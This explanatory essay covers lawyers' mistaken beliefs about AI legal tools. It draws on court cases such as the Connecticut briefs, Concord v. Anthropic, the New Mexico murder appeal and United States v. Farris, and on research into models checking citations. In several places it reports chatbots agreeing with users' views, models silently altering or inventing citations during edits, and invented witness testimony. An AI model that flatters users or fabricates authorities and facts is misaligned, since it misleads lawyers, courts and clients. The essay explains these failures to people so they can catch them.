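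Chatbots also tend to agree with what the user seems to think, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people often rate agreement highly. This can lead a chatbot to apologise for citing a real case because the user sounds doubtful. In the screenshots, however, ChatGPT still defended the cases when Schwartz's last question leaned towards "fake", so its earlier claims probably had more influence than his wording. Starting a new conversation removes those claims but does not change the model's training.

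A chatbot's answer that a case is real can be weak evidence, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot says "real" for 95% of real cases and 80% of invented ones, and a lawyer thinks a particular case is equally likely to be either. Out of 200 such cases, 100 are real and 100 are invented. The chatbot says "real" for 95 of the real cases and 80 of the invented ones, or 175 in all. Since 95 of those 175 are real, the chatbot's answer raises the chance that the lawyer's case is real from 50% to only about 54%.

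Now suppose the lawyer uses a database search that finds 99% of real cases and 1% of invented ones. Out of the same 200 cases, it finds 99 real ones and one invented one, so a case it finds has a 99% chance of being real.

In general, a positive answer multiplies the odds that a case is real by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after the answer = odds before × (share of real cases that get a "yes" ÷ share of invented cases that get a "yes")

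The ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, for the chatbot and 99 ÷ 1, or 99, for the database. The two tools confirm real cases at almost the same rate, but the chatbot confirms invented ones far more often. A lawyer who tests it only on famous decisions won't discover this.

With the same made-up rates, a "no" from the chatbot would be more informative than a "yes". It would answer "no" for 5 of the real cases and 20 of the invented ones, so a "no" would lower the chance that a case is real from 50% to 20%. A lawyer who already has good reason to doubt a case learns even less from a "yes". By mid-April 2023, Schwartz knew that others could not find *Varghese*. If he had then put the chance that it was real at 5%, a "yes" from the chatbot should have raised that to about 6%.

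The 1% allows for accidents like the one in June 2023, when the fake case *Varghese* was on Westlaw and LexisNexis for a few days, as ChatGPT had claimed. According to UNC Law Library, the two databases also linked the citations inside it to other fake cases.

Asking more chatbots does not help much. Suppose three chatbots have the same rates as in the example and err independently. Three "yes" answers would raise the lawyer's confidence that a case is real from 50% to about 63%. In practice their errors are not independent, because developers train chatbots on much of the same public text, so the true figure would be lower.

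Asking one model twice is an even weaker check, because it may repeat its mistake. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, reused 300 entries from an older dataset by Dahl and colleagues. Each entry contains two answers from a language model asked to state the main holding of a real case. Dahl and colleagues had marked an answer as a hallucination if the two disagreed, knowing that this would miss some errors. The two answers agreed in 115 entries. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 on Westlaw and could confirm only 42, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers (63%) were wrong. The models were early ones, though, and stating a holding is harder than saying whether a case exists.

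### When a model can check citations

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether models can find citation errors in someone else's writing. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The errors were citations that led nowhere, case names joined to another case's citation, wrong page references, slightly altered quotations and false descriptions of what a court had held. The excerpts and the 300 holdings made 1,300 items, of which they used 390 for the test.

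Liu and colleagues tested five models on the task in two ways. In one, the model only read the excerpt and listed the errors. In the other, it worked as an agent, a program that chooses an action and reads the result before choosing the next. The agent had up to 30 steps and could look up citations on CourtListener, read the opinions there and search the web. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and similar tools.

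| Model | Errors found without search | Errors found with search | Correct flags without search | Correct flags with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | not tested | 62.8% | not tested | 76.1% |

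All five models found more errors when they could search. GPT-5 found over half even without searching, so a model's training contains some useful information about citations. But the models had an easier task than Schwartz's chatbot, because they were told to look for errors and the text did not come from their own earlier answers.

With search, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B caught every nonexistent citation, and Claude Code caught 93.5%. These results slightly overstate the models' ability, because Liu and colleagues invented reporters for the fake citations, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, and a model might recognise such a fake from the abbreviation alone. The *Varghese* citation had a real reporter and a plausible volume number. The mismatched names are a closer comparison, since the *Varghese* citation leads into a different case. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5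 Flash also caught every mismatched name, and Claude Code caught 83.8%.

The kinds of error in *Noland* were harder to find. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the false descriptions, while Claude Code found 71.7% and 66.4%. GPT-5 found 52.8% of the wrong page references, and Claude Code found 3.6%. The free copies of many opinions lack the official page numbers, so a model often could not have checked those references.

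Search also produced false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener look-up did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of them as errors, and GPT-5 reported 25.0%. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof that a case was fake. Schwartz made the opposite mistake by giving missing records almost no weight. GPT-5 often looked further and confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources, such as later opinions that cite the same case.

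CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations in the original briefs, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A case cited that way may well be real even if CourtListener doesn't have it. Failing to find a decision from the *Federal Reporter* is a much stronger sign that something is wrong.

Some of the apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes that lawyers had made years earlier. One brief cited "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*, and another cited a Supreme Court decision to volume 587 instead of 567. Liu and colleagues found more than ten such mistakes this way and corrected their answer key.

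An agent can also stop before it has checked everything. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, although the typical excerpt had only two case citations. In a sample of the errors it missed (nonexistent citations, mismatched names and altered quotations), 36.7% involved citations it had not verified when it ran out of steps. Another 30.6% came from lapses such as finishing early or overlooking part of the text. It often repeated searches that had already failed. In 8.2% of the excerpts it searched an opinion again after a successful search, which sometimes cast doubt on a correct finding, so more checking by the same model does not always improve the result.

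These problems would probably be worse in a full brief, since the longest one Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations. A lawyer who asks an agent to check a brief should have it list, for each citation, the opinion it opened and the passage it relied on, so the lawyer can see which citations the agent never got to.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT invents citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on real filings that had contained hallucinations, to eight models that had each been ChatGPT's free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 citations. The researchers counted a citation as a hallucination if it led to no case or to a case with a different name, so false quotations and descriptions did not count.

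The rate of false citations fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain one or two false ones on average. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. GPT-5.1 was the latest model in the comparison, so these figures do not show whether the rate has fallen since.

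When a chatbot invents fewer citations, asking it whether they are real seems more reliable than it is. A chatbot that answered "real" every time would have been right about 93% of GPT-5.1's citations. If the fake ones were randomly distributed, a lawyer who asked that chatbot about five citations and then looked them all up would find every answer correct about seven times in ten, without learning whether the chatbot could recognise a fake.

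## Expecting edits and summaries to add nothing

A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases, and would never ask one to find a case, may still use one to shorten a draft, fix its formatting or condense a long record. The text already contains the facts and the law, so the lawyer may assume that the model needs no knowledge of its own and that the worst result would be clumsy prose.

### A brief that changed after the lawyer checked it

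In January 2026, Ian Gottlieb's firm filed briefs with the Connecticut Supreme Court in two appeals, *TOV Realty v. Suarez* and *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor*. In one dispute, a landlord tried to evict a tenant who had objected to a rent increase, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI*. The briefs contained false citations, and the court ordered the lawyers to explain them.

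Gottlieb answered that he had done the legal work properly and that the errors came later. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor*, a summary of the memorandum he filed on 19 February, he researched the law on Lexis and used ChatGPT only after the initial drafting. Read (2026) reports in *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* that the lawyers had asked ChatGPT to limit duplicate passages, meet the court's word count and format the filings. "Counsel did not notice that AI had intuitively made changes," the lawyers wrote.

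Gottlieb gave much the same account at a hearing in July. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Hartford Courant's report, reports that he did the research, wrote the drafts and checked their citations, then pasted the drafts into ChatGPT to save time and improve the writing. The court noted that ChatGPT had added some citations and altered others without his knowledge.

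Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs* reports seven errors and says the court attributed them to negligence. The court ordered Gottlieb to take six hours of legal education, three of them on generative AI. He and his firm must also each give $1,000 to a professional organisation that trains lawyers to use generative AI.

Yale law students found the false citations while working on a brief against Gottlieb's client. They pointed out, for example, that one quoted phrase did not appear in the case he cited, "nor has any other court ever written this phrase". Gottlieb read their brief on the evening of 10 February, reported the problem to the court's chief clerk the next day and filed corrections two days later. By then the errors had been in the January briefs for a month. InternetUA reports that the earlier papers asking the court to take the appeals also contained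 false citations.

His explanation favors him, since it says he did careful work before the mistake. But it stayed consistent from February to July, unlike Schwartz's in *Mata*, and a saved draft and chat history could confirm or refute it. It also fits the small number of errors, although seven false citations could have come either from a chatbot that did all the research or from one that copied out a sound brief and got a few things wrong.

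A chatbot that returns a full edited draft has written all of it, including the parts that match the original. The phrase "intuitively made changes" suggests that Gottlieb probably pictured an assistant who did the formatting and then, unasked, altered some citations.

A Connecticut court rule on generative AI, in force since June 2026, explicitly covers editing. In the text reproduced by Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, anyone who uses such a tool "in the creation or editing" of a filed document must verify all citations, authorities and evidence "produced by generative AI". A lawyer with Gottlieb's belief could conclude from this that he had nothing to verify, because he had found the citations himself and the tool had only formatted them. A duty to check every citation in an edited document would work better, because the lawyer would not need to know which ones the model had changed.

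### Two expert declarations

In two federal cases from 2025, the errors were in sworn statements by expert witnesses. The judges disregarded some or all of the evidence and did not sanction any lawyers. The rulings are still useful here because in each case someone described a narrow task they had given to a model.

The first case is *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by music publishers before a federal court in California. The publishers wanted Anthropic to hand over a sample of 25 million records, and Anthropic offered 1 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, supported the smaller figure with an article about margins of error. The footnote citing it linked to a real article but gave the wrong title and authors.

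In a sworn declaration, Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), explained that it had used Claude to format the citations. According to the firm, its team then read the linked article and confirmed that it supported Chen's point. The team corrected the volume and page numbers but did not notice that the title and authors were wrong, or that Claude had introduced wording errors in two footnotes.

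The lawyers checked the citation after the model had formatted it and found mistakes, but they missed the worst one, the false title. Perhaps they expected a formatting tool to get numbers wrong but not to rename an article. They were mainly checking whether the source supported the claim, which only requires the article itself. To catch the false title, they would have had to compare each item in the footnote with the article's first page.

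Anthropic called the error "an honest citation mistake". The publishers objected to this description in Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), saying there was no dispute that the declaration contained hallucinations. Both descriptions are fair, because Chen had relied on a real article but no article existed with the title given in the footnote.

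In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Judge van Keulen struck the paragraph that cited the article, held that the mistake undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, and set the sample size at 5 million. Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration* reproduces the passage in which she called the problem serious. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) reports that she found it unclear how the error "could have escaped correction" during a manual check.

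The second case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, concerned a Minnesota law against deepfakes meant to harm candidates or sway elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a review of such cases by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes the irony that an expert on the dangers of AI had drafted his declaration with a language model. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

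Hancock used GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, to help write a first draft, not just to format it. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that he typed "[cite]" into his prompts at three points where he meant to add sources later, including an article of his own. GPT-4o filled in the placeholders, and he did not notice. The plaintiffs' reply brief, from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), quotes his statement that he had "cut and pasted" the text into his Word document. He also said he had edited it "extensively", which the brief treats as implausible given what remained in the text.

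Hancock's account is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than Gottlieb's, because Hancock may never have formed a view about what GPT-4o would do with "[cite]". He wrote the note for himself, and when he returned to the draft, no gap remained to remind him of the missing source. But his account does show that knowing a great deal about false content gives little protection against this error.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in January 2025. According to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, she said she did not fault Hancock for using AI in research but objected to experts and lawyers letting it replace their own judgment. Ellison's office had not known about the fake citations. Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison* adds that Provinzino thought the reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking an expert witness about AI use.

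### How a rewrite alters what nobody asked it to alter

A word processor stores a document as a string of characters and changes only the ones a command applies to. If a lawyer makes a heading bold or deletes a sentence on page 3, the citations on page 9 stay the same.

When a lawyer pastes a draft into a chatbot and asks for an improved version, the model writes a whole new document, producing the unchanged parts in the same way as the changed ones. When it reaches a citation, copying the original from the draft is usually by far the most likely continuation, so most of the brief comes back intact. But the model has no separate step that protects citations or quotations from being rewritten.

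In the passage below, the cases and the reporter, "Ex. Rep.", are made up for illustration. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to tighten these three lines and make the citations consistent.

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A landlord must give written notice before raising the rent. *Alder v. Birch*, 12 Ex. Rep. 340, 344 (1988). | A landlord must give written notice before raising rent. *Alder v. Birch*, 12 Ex. Rep. 340, 344 (1988). |
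| 2 | The notice must state the new amount, and "a tenant who receives no such statement owes only the old rent." *Cedar v. Dale*, 31 Ex. Rep. 77 (1996). | The notice must state the new amount; otherwise, "a tenant owes only the old rent." *Cedar v. Dale*, 31 Ex. Rep. 77, 81 (1996). |
| 3 | Courts have applied this rule to spoken leases. [cite] | Courts have applied this rule to oral leases. *Elm v. Frost*, 45 Ex. Rep. 210 (2003). |

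Line 1 is fine. In line 2, the model shortened the sentence as asked, but it cut words from inside the quotation marks, so the brief now quotes a sentence the court never wrote. Asking a model to meet a word limit can easily lead to this kind of error, which may be how a phrase no court has used got into the Connecticut filings. The model also added a page number, 81, because the citation in line 1 has one and the lawyer asked for consistency. The quotation may or may not be on that page.

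In line 3, the model has replaced the placeholder with an invented case. A person reads "[cite]" as a note that something is missing. In the text a model learned from, a sentence like this one usually has a citation after it, so a citation is a likely continuation. An incomplete reference has a similar effect. A properly formatted citation needs a title and authors, but if Claude had only a link to Chen's article and did not open it, it had neither to copy.

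The models in Demir's experiment showed a related tendency when they picked a wrong holding instead of answering "none of these".

A lawyer who reads only the edited version of these lines will find it better than the original, with fewer words, matching citations and no gap. Spot checks may not help, because most citations in an edited brief will be like the one in line 1. If one citation out of 40 is wrong and the lawyer checks five at random, the chance of catching it is one in eight.

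Court rulings cannot show how often a rewrite damages a citation, since nobody brings the intact briefs to a judge's attention. But hypothetical rates can show why a careful lawyer might come to trust the process. Suppose a model copies each citation correctly 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent. A brief with 40 citations then has a 96% chance of coming back with all of them intact. A lawyer who edits ten such briefs has about a two-in-three chance of never getting a damaged citation, and would reasonably feel that experience had confirmed that edits add nothing. At 99% accuracy, a single brief would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error.

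Some newer tools do work more like a word processor. The model writes find-and-replace commands for a file, and ordinary software carries them out, so the rest of the text stays the same. The model still generates the replacement text, which can contain any of the errors above. A user may not know whether a product is replacing a few phrases or rewriting the whole document.

### A murder trial with four extra witnesses

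Almost every sentence in a summary is supposed to be new, so the model cannot rely on copying. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, used ChatGPT for summarising when he handled Oscar Sandoval's appeal against a murder conviction. On 9 September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt over the resulting brief.

The brief described testimony from four people who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed to three real people testimony they did not give, as Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) recounts from the court's order. In the brief, one man testified that Sandoval had threatened him, his wife testified about the threats, and another witness described the gunman's clothing and appearance. The brief also misdescribed two of the court's own decisions.

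Aarons told the justices that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report. "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings," he said (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*).

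Several things could have gone wrong between the transcript and the brief. A murder trial transcript can fill thousands of pages, and chatbots limit how much text the model can take in at once, so the product may pass on only part of a long upload. A computer-generated transcript may also contain wrong names or fail to mark who is speaking. Either problem leaves gaps, and a model asked for a complete account of a trial will tend to fill them with invented details. But a wrong name alone would not explain testimony that nobody gave.

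The invented material is typical of an account of a murder trial, where police officers usually testify and witnesses often describe what the gunman wore. The model did not slant the account towards the defence, whereas ChatGPT gave a slanted answer when Schwartz asked it to argue a point. If anything, the false testimony about threats would have hurt Sandoval, even though his own lawyer filed the brief.

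Aarons may have used ChatGPT for more than a summary. He told Reuters that he had used it to summarise the trial, but the court found that he had used it to prepare the brief and had checked neither its facts nor its law. The two misdescribed decisions also suggest that ChatGPT wrote some of the argument, because a trial transcript would not normally contain an analysis of Supreme Court precedent. The descriptions could have come from the "other case materials", but that seems less likely.

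The justices found it hard to believe that Aarons did not know the risk. C. Shannon Bacon asked whether he watched the news, since lawyers relying on hallucinations were "an above-the-fold story every single day". Another justice said that a 13-year-old nephew and a 75-year-old stepmother both knew about hallucinations. But most of those news stories are about invented cases and misquoted law. Someone who read them could learn never to ask a chatbot for precedent but still assume it can summarise a document correctly. Aarons's statement that he had not understood the degree to which AI could "hallucinate" facts fits this explanation, but a lawyer who had just been careless would say the same thing.

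The court fined Aarons $5,000, referred him to the state's Disciplinary Board and barred him from appearing before the court until any disciplinary proceedings end. It also struck all the briefs in the appeal and appointed the public defender's office to represent Sandoval. It did so partly because Aarons had not told Sandoval about the false statements or the order to explain them, and the justices concluded that he lacked remorse.

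### Checking the version that goes to court

Gottlieb says he checked his citations, and the check probably worked on the draft he had at the time, but it didn't cover the version he filed. The briefs in *Noland* had the same problem, because the lawyer "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and did not read them again. A lawyer who edits with a model should check the citations after it finishes, and check them again if the text goes back to the model for any reason, including a last cut to meet a word limit.

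After an edit, the lawyer still has the earlier draft and can compare the two versions in a word processor, which marks every difference without using a language model. If Gottlieb kept his checked draft, a comparison would have marked each citation that ChatGPT added or altered. This works best after a light edit. When a model has reworded every sentence, nearly everything is marked as a change, and it may be simpler to check all the citations from scratch. Counting the citations before and after also helps, since an edit for length should not add any.

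In *Concord*, the lawyers needed to compare every part of the reference with the source. Opening the link was useful because it would have exposed a wholly invented article, but a link can work even when the citation gives the wrong author, title or publication.

A summary is harder to check than an edit because there is no earlier version of its sentences to compare it with. A free case database doesn't help, since the facts are in the trial record. Comparing the names in the brief with the court's list of witnesses would have exposed the four invented people in minutes. To find the false testimony attributed to real witnesses, Aarons would have had to check each statement against the transcript. Asking ChatGPT for a page number for every statement would have made this faster, but a model can get page numbers wrong too, and checking the cited pages would not show what it left out.

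A full check of a summary can therefore take nearly as long as reading the record, which is the work the lawyer hoped to avoid. A lawyer who was at the trial might immediately notice an unfamiliar police officer in the summary. Aarons, who took the case on appeal, may have had no memory of the trial to check the summary against, and so needed the transcript more.

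## Assuming legal research products cannot invent cases

A lawyer who has read about *Mata* may conclude that ChatGPT is the problem and that a tool made for lawyers is safe. Some employers encourage this view. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence in the United States. One said the office had told its staff to "stay away from it outside of Lexis or Westlaw". This rule makes sense for protecting client confidentiality, the main concern of everyone interviewed. But it can easily lead staff to stop checking the answers they get from approved tools.

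The belief that legal research products cannot invent cases is closer to the truth than Schwartz's was. Westlaw and Lexis contain real opinions, and their AI features can retrieve them. The belief is still mistaken, because a model writing from real opinions can write things that are not in them. Some lawyers also trust a platform because their firm supplied it, without knowing whether it has any opinions to retrieve.

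### A firm's own platform in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*

Stephanie and Matthew Wadsworth were suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire. In January 2025 their lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to exclude evidence before trial. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025).

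Rudwin Ayala had written the motions. He worked for Morgan & Morgan, a large personal injury firm, and had 15 years of experience. He uploaded his draft to MX2.law, a platform the firm had launched, and asked it to add "Federal Case law from Wyoming setting forth requirements for motions in limine". Then he typed "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He also asked for a new paragraph arguing, with support from Wyoming federal cases, that the jury should not be told a discarded cigarette had started the fire. He made several similar requests and put the results in the motions without checking them.

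The cigarette prompt resembles Schwartz's prompts in *Mata* because it specified the result that the cases should support. The first prompt only asked for the ordinary rules on a very common kind of motion, and any collection of Wyoming federal opinions should contain real decisions on that. Eight of the nine cases were invented, which suggests that MX2.law was not searching such a collection when it answered Ayala, or that the model made little use of the search results, though the ruling does not establish which.

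Judge Kelly Rankin wrote that MX2.law appears to be "an in-house database" and that a hallucination occurs when an "AI database" generates fake sources. The word "database" makes the problem harder to understand, even in a judge's explanation, because a database returns records that somebody put into it.

Walmart and Jetson had suspected that the fake cases came from ChatGPT, because it identified one of them when their lawyers asked about it. Rankin pointed out that ChatGPT might have been responding to what those lawyers had typed earlier in the conversation, and accepted that Ayala had used MX2.law.

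### What Ayala and his firm said about the platform

In *Plaintiffs' Response to Court's Order to Show Cause*, Morgan, Ayala and Goody (2025) first explained, in only a few sentences, that the firm's platform had "hallucinated" the cases while assisting a lawyer. Three days later, Ayala's supervisor, Morgan (2025), gave a fuller account in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*. Morgan swore that Ayala had "misunderstood our internal A.I. support" and had thought it was "fully capable of researching and drafting briefs".

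In a filing quoted in Tampa Free Press' *Lawyers Of Florida-Based Morgan & Morgan Caught Citing Fake Cases*, Ayala called his reliance on "the query results" misplaced. He had not verified that the citations were accurate "as I expected them to be". People who use databases talk about queries and results, so his wording fits the belief that Morgan attributed to him, but he wrote it after the court had threatened to punish him.

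Ayala's earlier work is better evidence. Rankin noted that Ayala's other filings in the case appeared to cite real decisions, many with Westlaw numbers, so he apparently had Westlaw and was used to working with it. Ayala also said that he had never used AI in this way before. A lawyer who moves from a database to a new tool, and doesn't look up the new tool's cases in the database, probably thinks the new tool does the same job. Ayala might also have been in a hurry. Rankin thought Ayala's access to Westlaw made his conduct worse, since the lawyers in *Mata* had only limited access to a cheaper database.

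Morgan swore that the platform "was never intended to be relied on" for research and drafting without verification. The firm had introduced it with training in November 2024, and Morgan listed Ayala among the lawyers involved. Rankin accepted the firm's evidence that it had trained employees not to use the platform as Ayala did, and took no action against the firm.

This account was in the firm's interest, just as Ayala's was in his own, but both can be true. Ayala could have been trained in November and still had the wrong idea in January, especially if the training consisted of a general warning to verify.

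The fake citations had visible defects. None gave the page of the supporting passage. Citations with a Westlaw or Lexis number should include the full date, which the databases supply when a user copies a citation, but these gave only the court and the year. Morgan and Taly Goody, the local counsel, could have noticed these defects, but neither had seen the motions before Ayala filed them with all three electronic signatures.

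Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. Morgan and Goody had to pay $1,000 each, because a signer cannot delegate the duty to check. Unlike Castel in *Mata*, Rankin did not have to find bad faith, because his circuit does not require it for Rule 11 sanctions. Ayala's belief about MX2.law therefore had little bearing on whether he broke the rule, but his honesty reduced the fine. He and his colleagues withdrew the motions one day after the order to show cause and admitted the fabrication within four days.

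### Real cases with invented contents in *United States v. Farris*

Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, used CoCounsel, the AI platform that Thomson Reuters, one of the two big legal publishers, offers with Westlaw. The court had appointed him to represent John Farris, who had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing a sentence increase for having a leading role. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

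Every authority in question was real, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) explains. The brief contained three quotations that appear in none of the sources it cited for them. The judges looked further and found no relevant authority with similar wording, so this was not a matter of mixed-up citations. The brief also misdescribed two decisions:

| Decision | What the brief claimed | What the court had done |
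|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Washington* | Reversed an increase on similar facts | Upheld the increase |
| *United States v. Anthony* | Vacated an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone | Vacated it over how to count participants; the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor |

In *Mata*, Castel's order to file copies of the cases helped expose the fabrication, because the lawyers had no real opinions and filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. Howe could easily supply genuine copies of *Washington* and *Anthony*, so the judges also told him to discuss any discrepancies between the authorities and his briefs.

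Howe replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that he had then worked in that file for six hours, adding to it. He said his office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, he was "not familiar" with it, and he had never used it this way for an appeal. He conceded that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to verify them.

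He did not say he believed that a Westlaw product could not invent a quotation. The judges seem to have thought that the brand could lead lawyers to believe this, since they warned that lawyers must understand a tool's risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The six hours he spent on the brief fit that reading, because someone simply avoiding work would not spend that long. He may have put his effort into the argument and treated the quotations as finished. But "not familiar" could also mean that he had no clear idea how CoCounsel worked.

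The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from it and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris has to wait longer for a decision because a new lawyer must write new briefs.

### When lawyers name Westlaw or Lexis as the source

Other explanations name a trusted product but leave its role in the error unclear. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes two of them, from Louisiana and Washington, D.C. A third comes from an opinion published by the New York State Unified Court System. Demir briefly mentions a fourth, from *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a case that a federal court in New York considered in October 2026.

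| Filer | Explanation | Why it does not settle what the product did |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana lawyer | "Mistakenly verified" the citations with Westlaw Precision, not with Westlaw's "standalone legal database" | Another lawyer had produced the citations, and she could not supply the search history |
| Washington, D.C., lawyer | Used Lexis's Protégé as a "natural language search engine" and ignored Lexis's warning | The lawyer then edited the brief with other software and was unaware that quotations had been added |
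| New York lawyer | Used "West Law supported by Google Co-Pilot" and had no reason to think the citations false | Copilot is a Microsoft product, and the lawyer also blamed malware |
| Author of the *Mercante* filings | Took legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them | The admission concerns the author's checking, not the tool's search or sources |

The Louisiana lawyer's explanation is the hardest to accept. Lawyers verify a case in a database by opening it, and if she had tried to open a case that did not exist, she would have found nothing to read in any version of Westlaw. She might have asked an AI feature about the citations and taken its answer as verification, which would be the same mistake as asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. Or she might have checked very little, since she also wrote that she "failed to independently verify every citation". She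 said she did not have the search history because the lawyer who had produced the citations was suspended from practice. Without that history, nobody can tell whether Westlaw Precision invented anything.

The Washington lawyer reported having "never had a problem" with Protégé. This is weak evidence that the tool was reliable, because a user who does not open the cases will rarely discover that one has been misdescribed.

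A brand can also reassure a lawyer who is reviewing someone else's work. In *Cassata*, a New York suit over a house collapse, a junior lawyer used AI to research and write an argument, did not check it and falsely denied having used AI. The supervising lawyer believed the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. That belief could explain why a polished draft did not worry him, but he also had an incentive to claim it at a sanctions hearing.

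### Where retrieval goes wrong

Suppose a lawyer asks a legal research product for decisions that reversed a sentencing increase for leadership because the defendant had only helped. Errors can occur both when the software searches its collection of opinions and when the model writes an answer from the results.

The search may return the wrong opinion. A decision that upholds an increase uses mostly the same words as one that reverses it, so software that ranks passages by similarity can easily put the wrong one first. The search can also return a decision that a later court has overruled, or one from a court whose rulings don't bind the judge.

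The model may misread even the right opinion, because it receives only a passage and the outcome may be several pages further on. Rankin warned about this problem with ordinary database searches, where a highlighted excerpt "could very well be a losing party's arguments". A lawyer can read the rest of the opinion, but the model can do so only if the product lets it fetch more of the text.

Sometimes the model describes a source correctly but cites it for a claim the source doesn't support. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule is real, and its 30-day deadline would apply to a suit between two private parties, but the next paragraph, Rule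 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

Finally, if the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer from its training, which includes a good deal of case law. When Demir showed models only a case's citation and five possible holdings, the strongest picked the correct holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. This knowledge is often useful, but it can interfere even when the search succeeds. Demir cites earlier work in which models checking a claim sometimes followed their prior knowledge over the text they were given.

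The errors in the *Farris* brief look like several of these. *Washington* could be a wrong search result, or a relevant passage that the model misread. In *Anthony*, the court did vacate the increase, but the model supplied a reason that suited Howe's client. The three quotations appear to come from no document, so the model probably composed them. This is guesswork, because the ruling does not describe what CoCounsel retrieved. A lawyer would have the same difficulty, since the finished answer does not show which sentences came from an opinion and which came from the model.

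### What a working link proves

As with a chatbot that searches the web, a link to the right opinion proves that the case exists, but not that it supports the sentence next to the link. In the appeal-deadline example, the link would open a genuine rule on the right subject. Its first lines would seem to confirm the answer, and a reader would find the mistake only in the next paragraph. Taranukhin and Shwartz list other errors that this kind of check can miss, such as presenting a dissent as binding law or citing a rule that has since changed. They propose judging each claim by whether the source supports it for the court, date and facts at hand. The deadline answer would fail that test because the rule it cites does not apply.

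According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case in a court's opinion to the real case with the same citation. Software that matches only the volume and page number would make this mistake. A reader who sees that the link works but doesn't compare the case names would take the invented case for a real one.

Howe's brief cited page 985 of *Washington*. The court explained why it upheld the increase on pages 983 and 984, so if he had followed a link to the cited page, he would have been one page away from the passage that contradicted his brief. Searching the opinion for the quoted words would have shown even more quickly that they do not appear in it.

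### How often the products made errors

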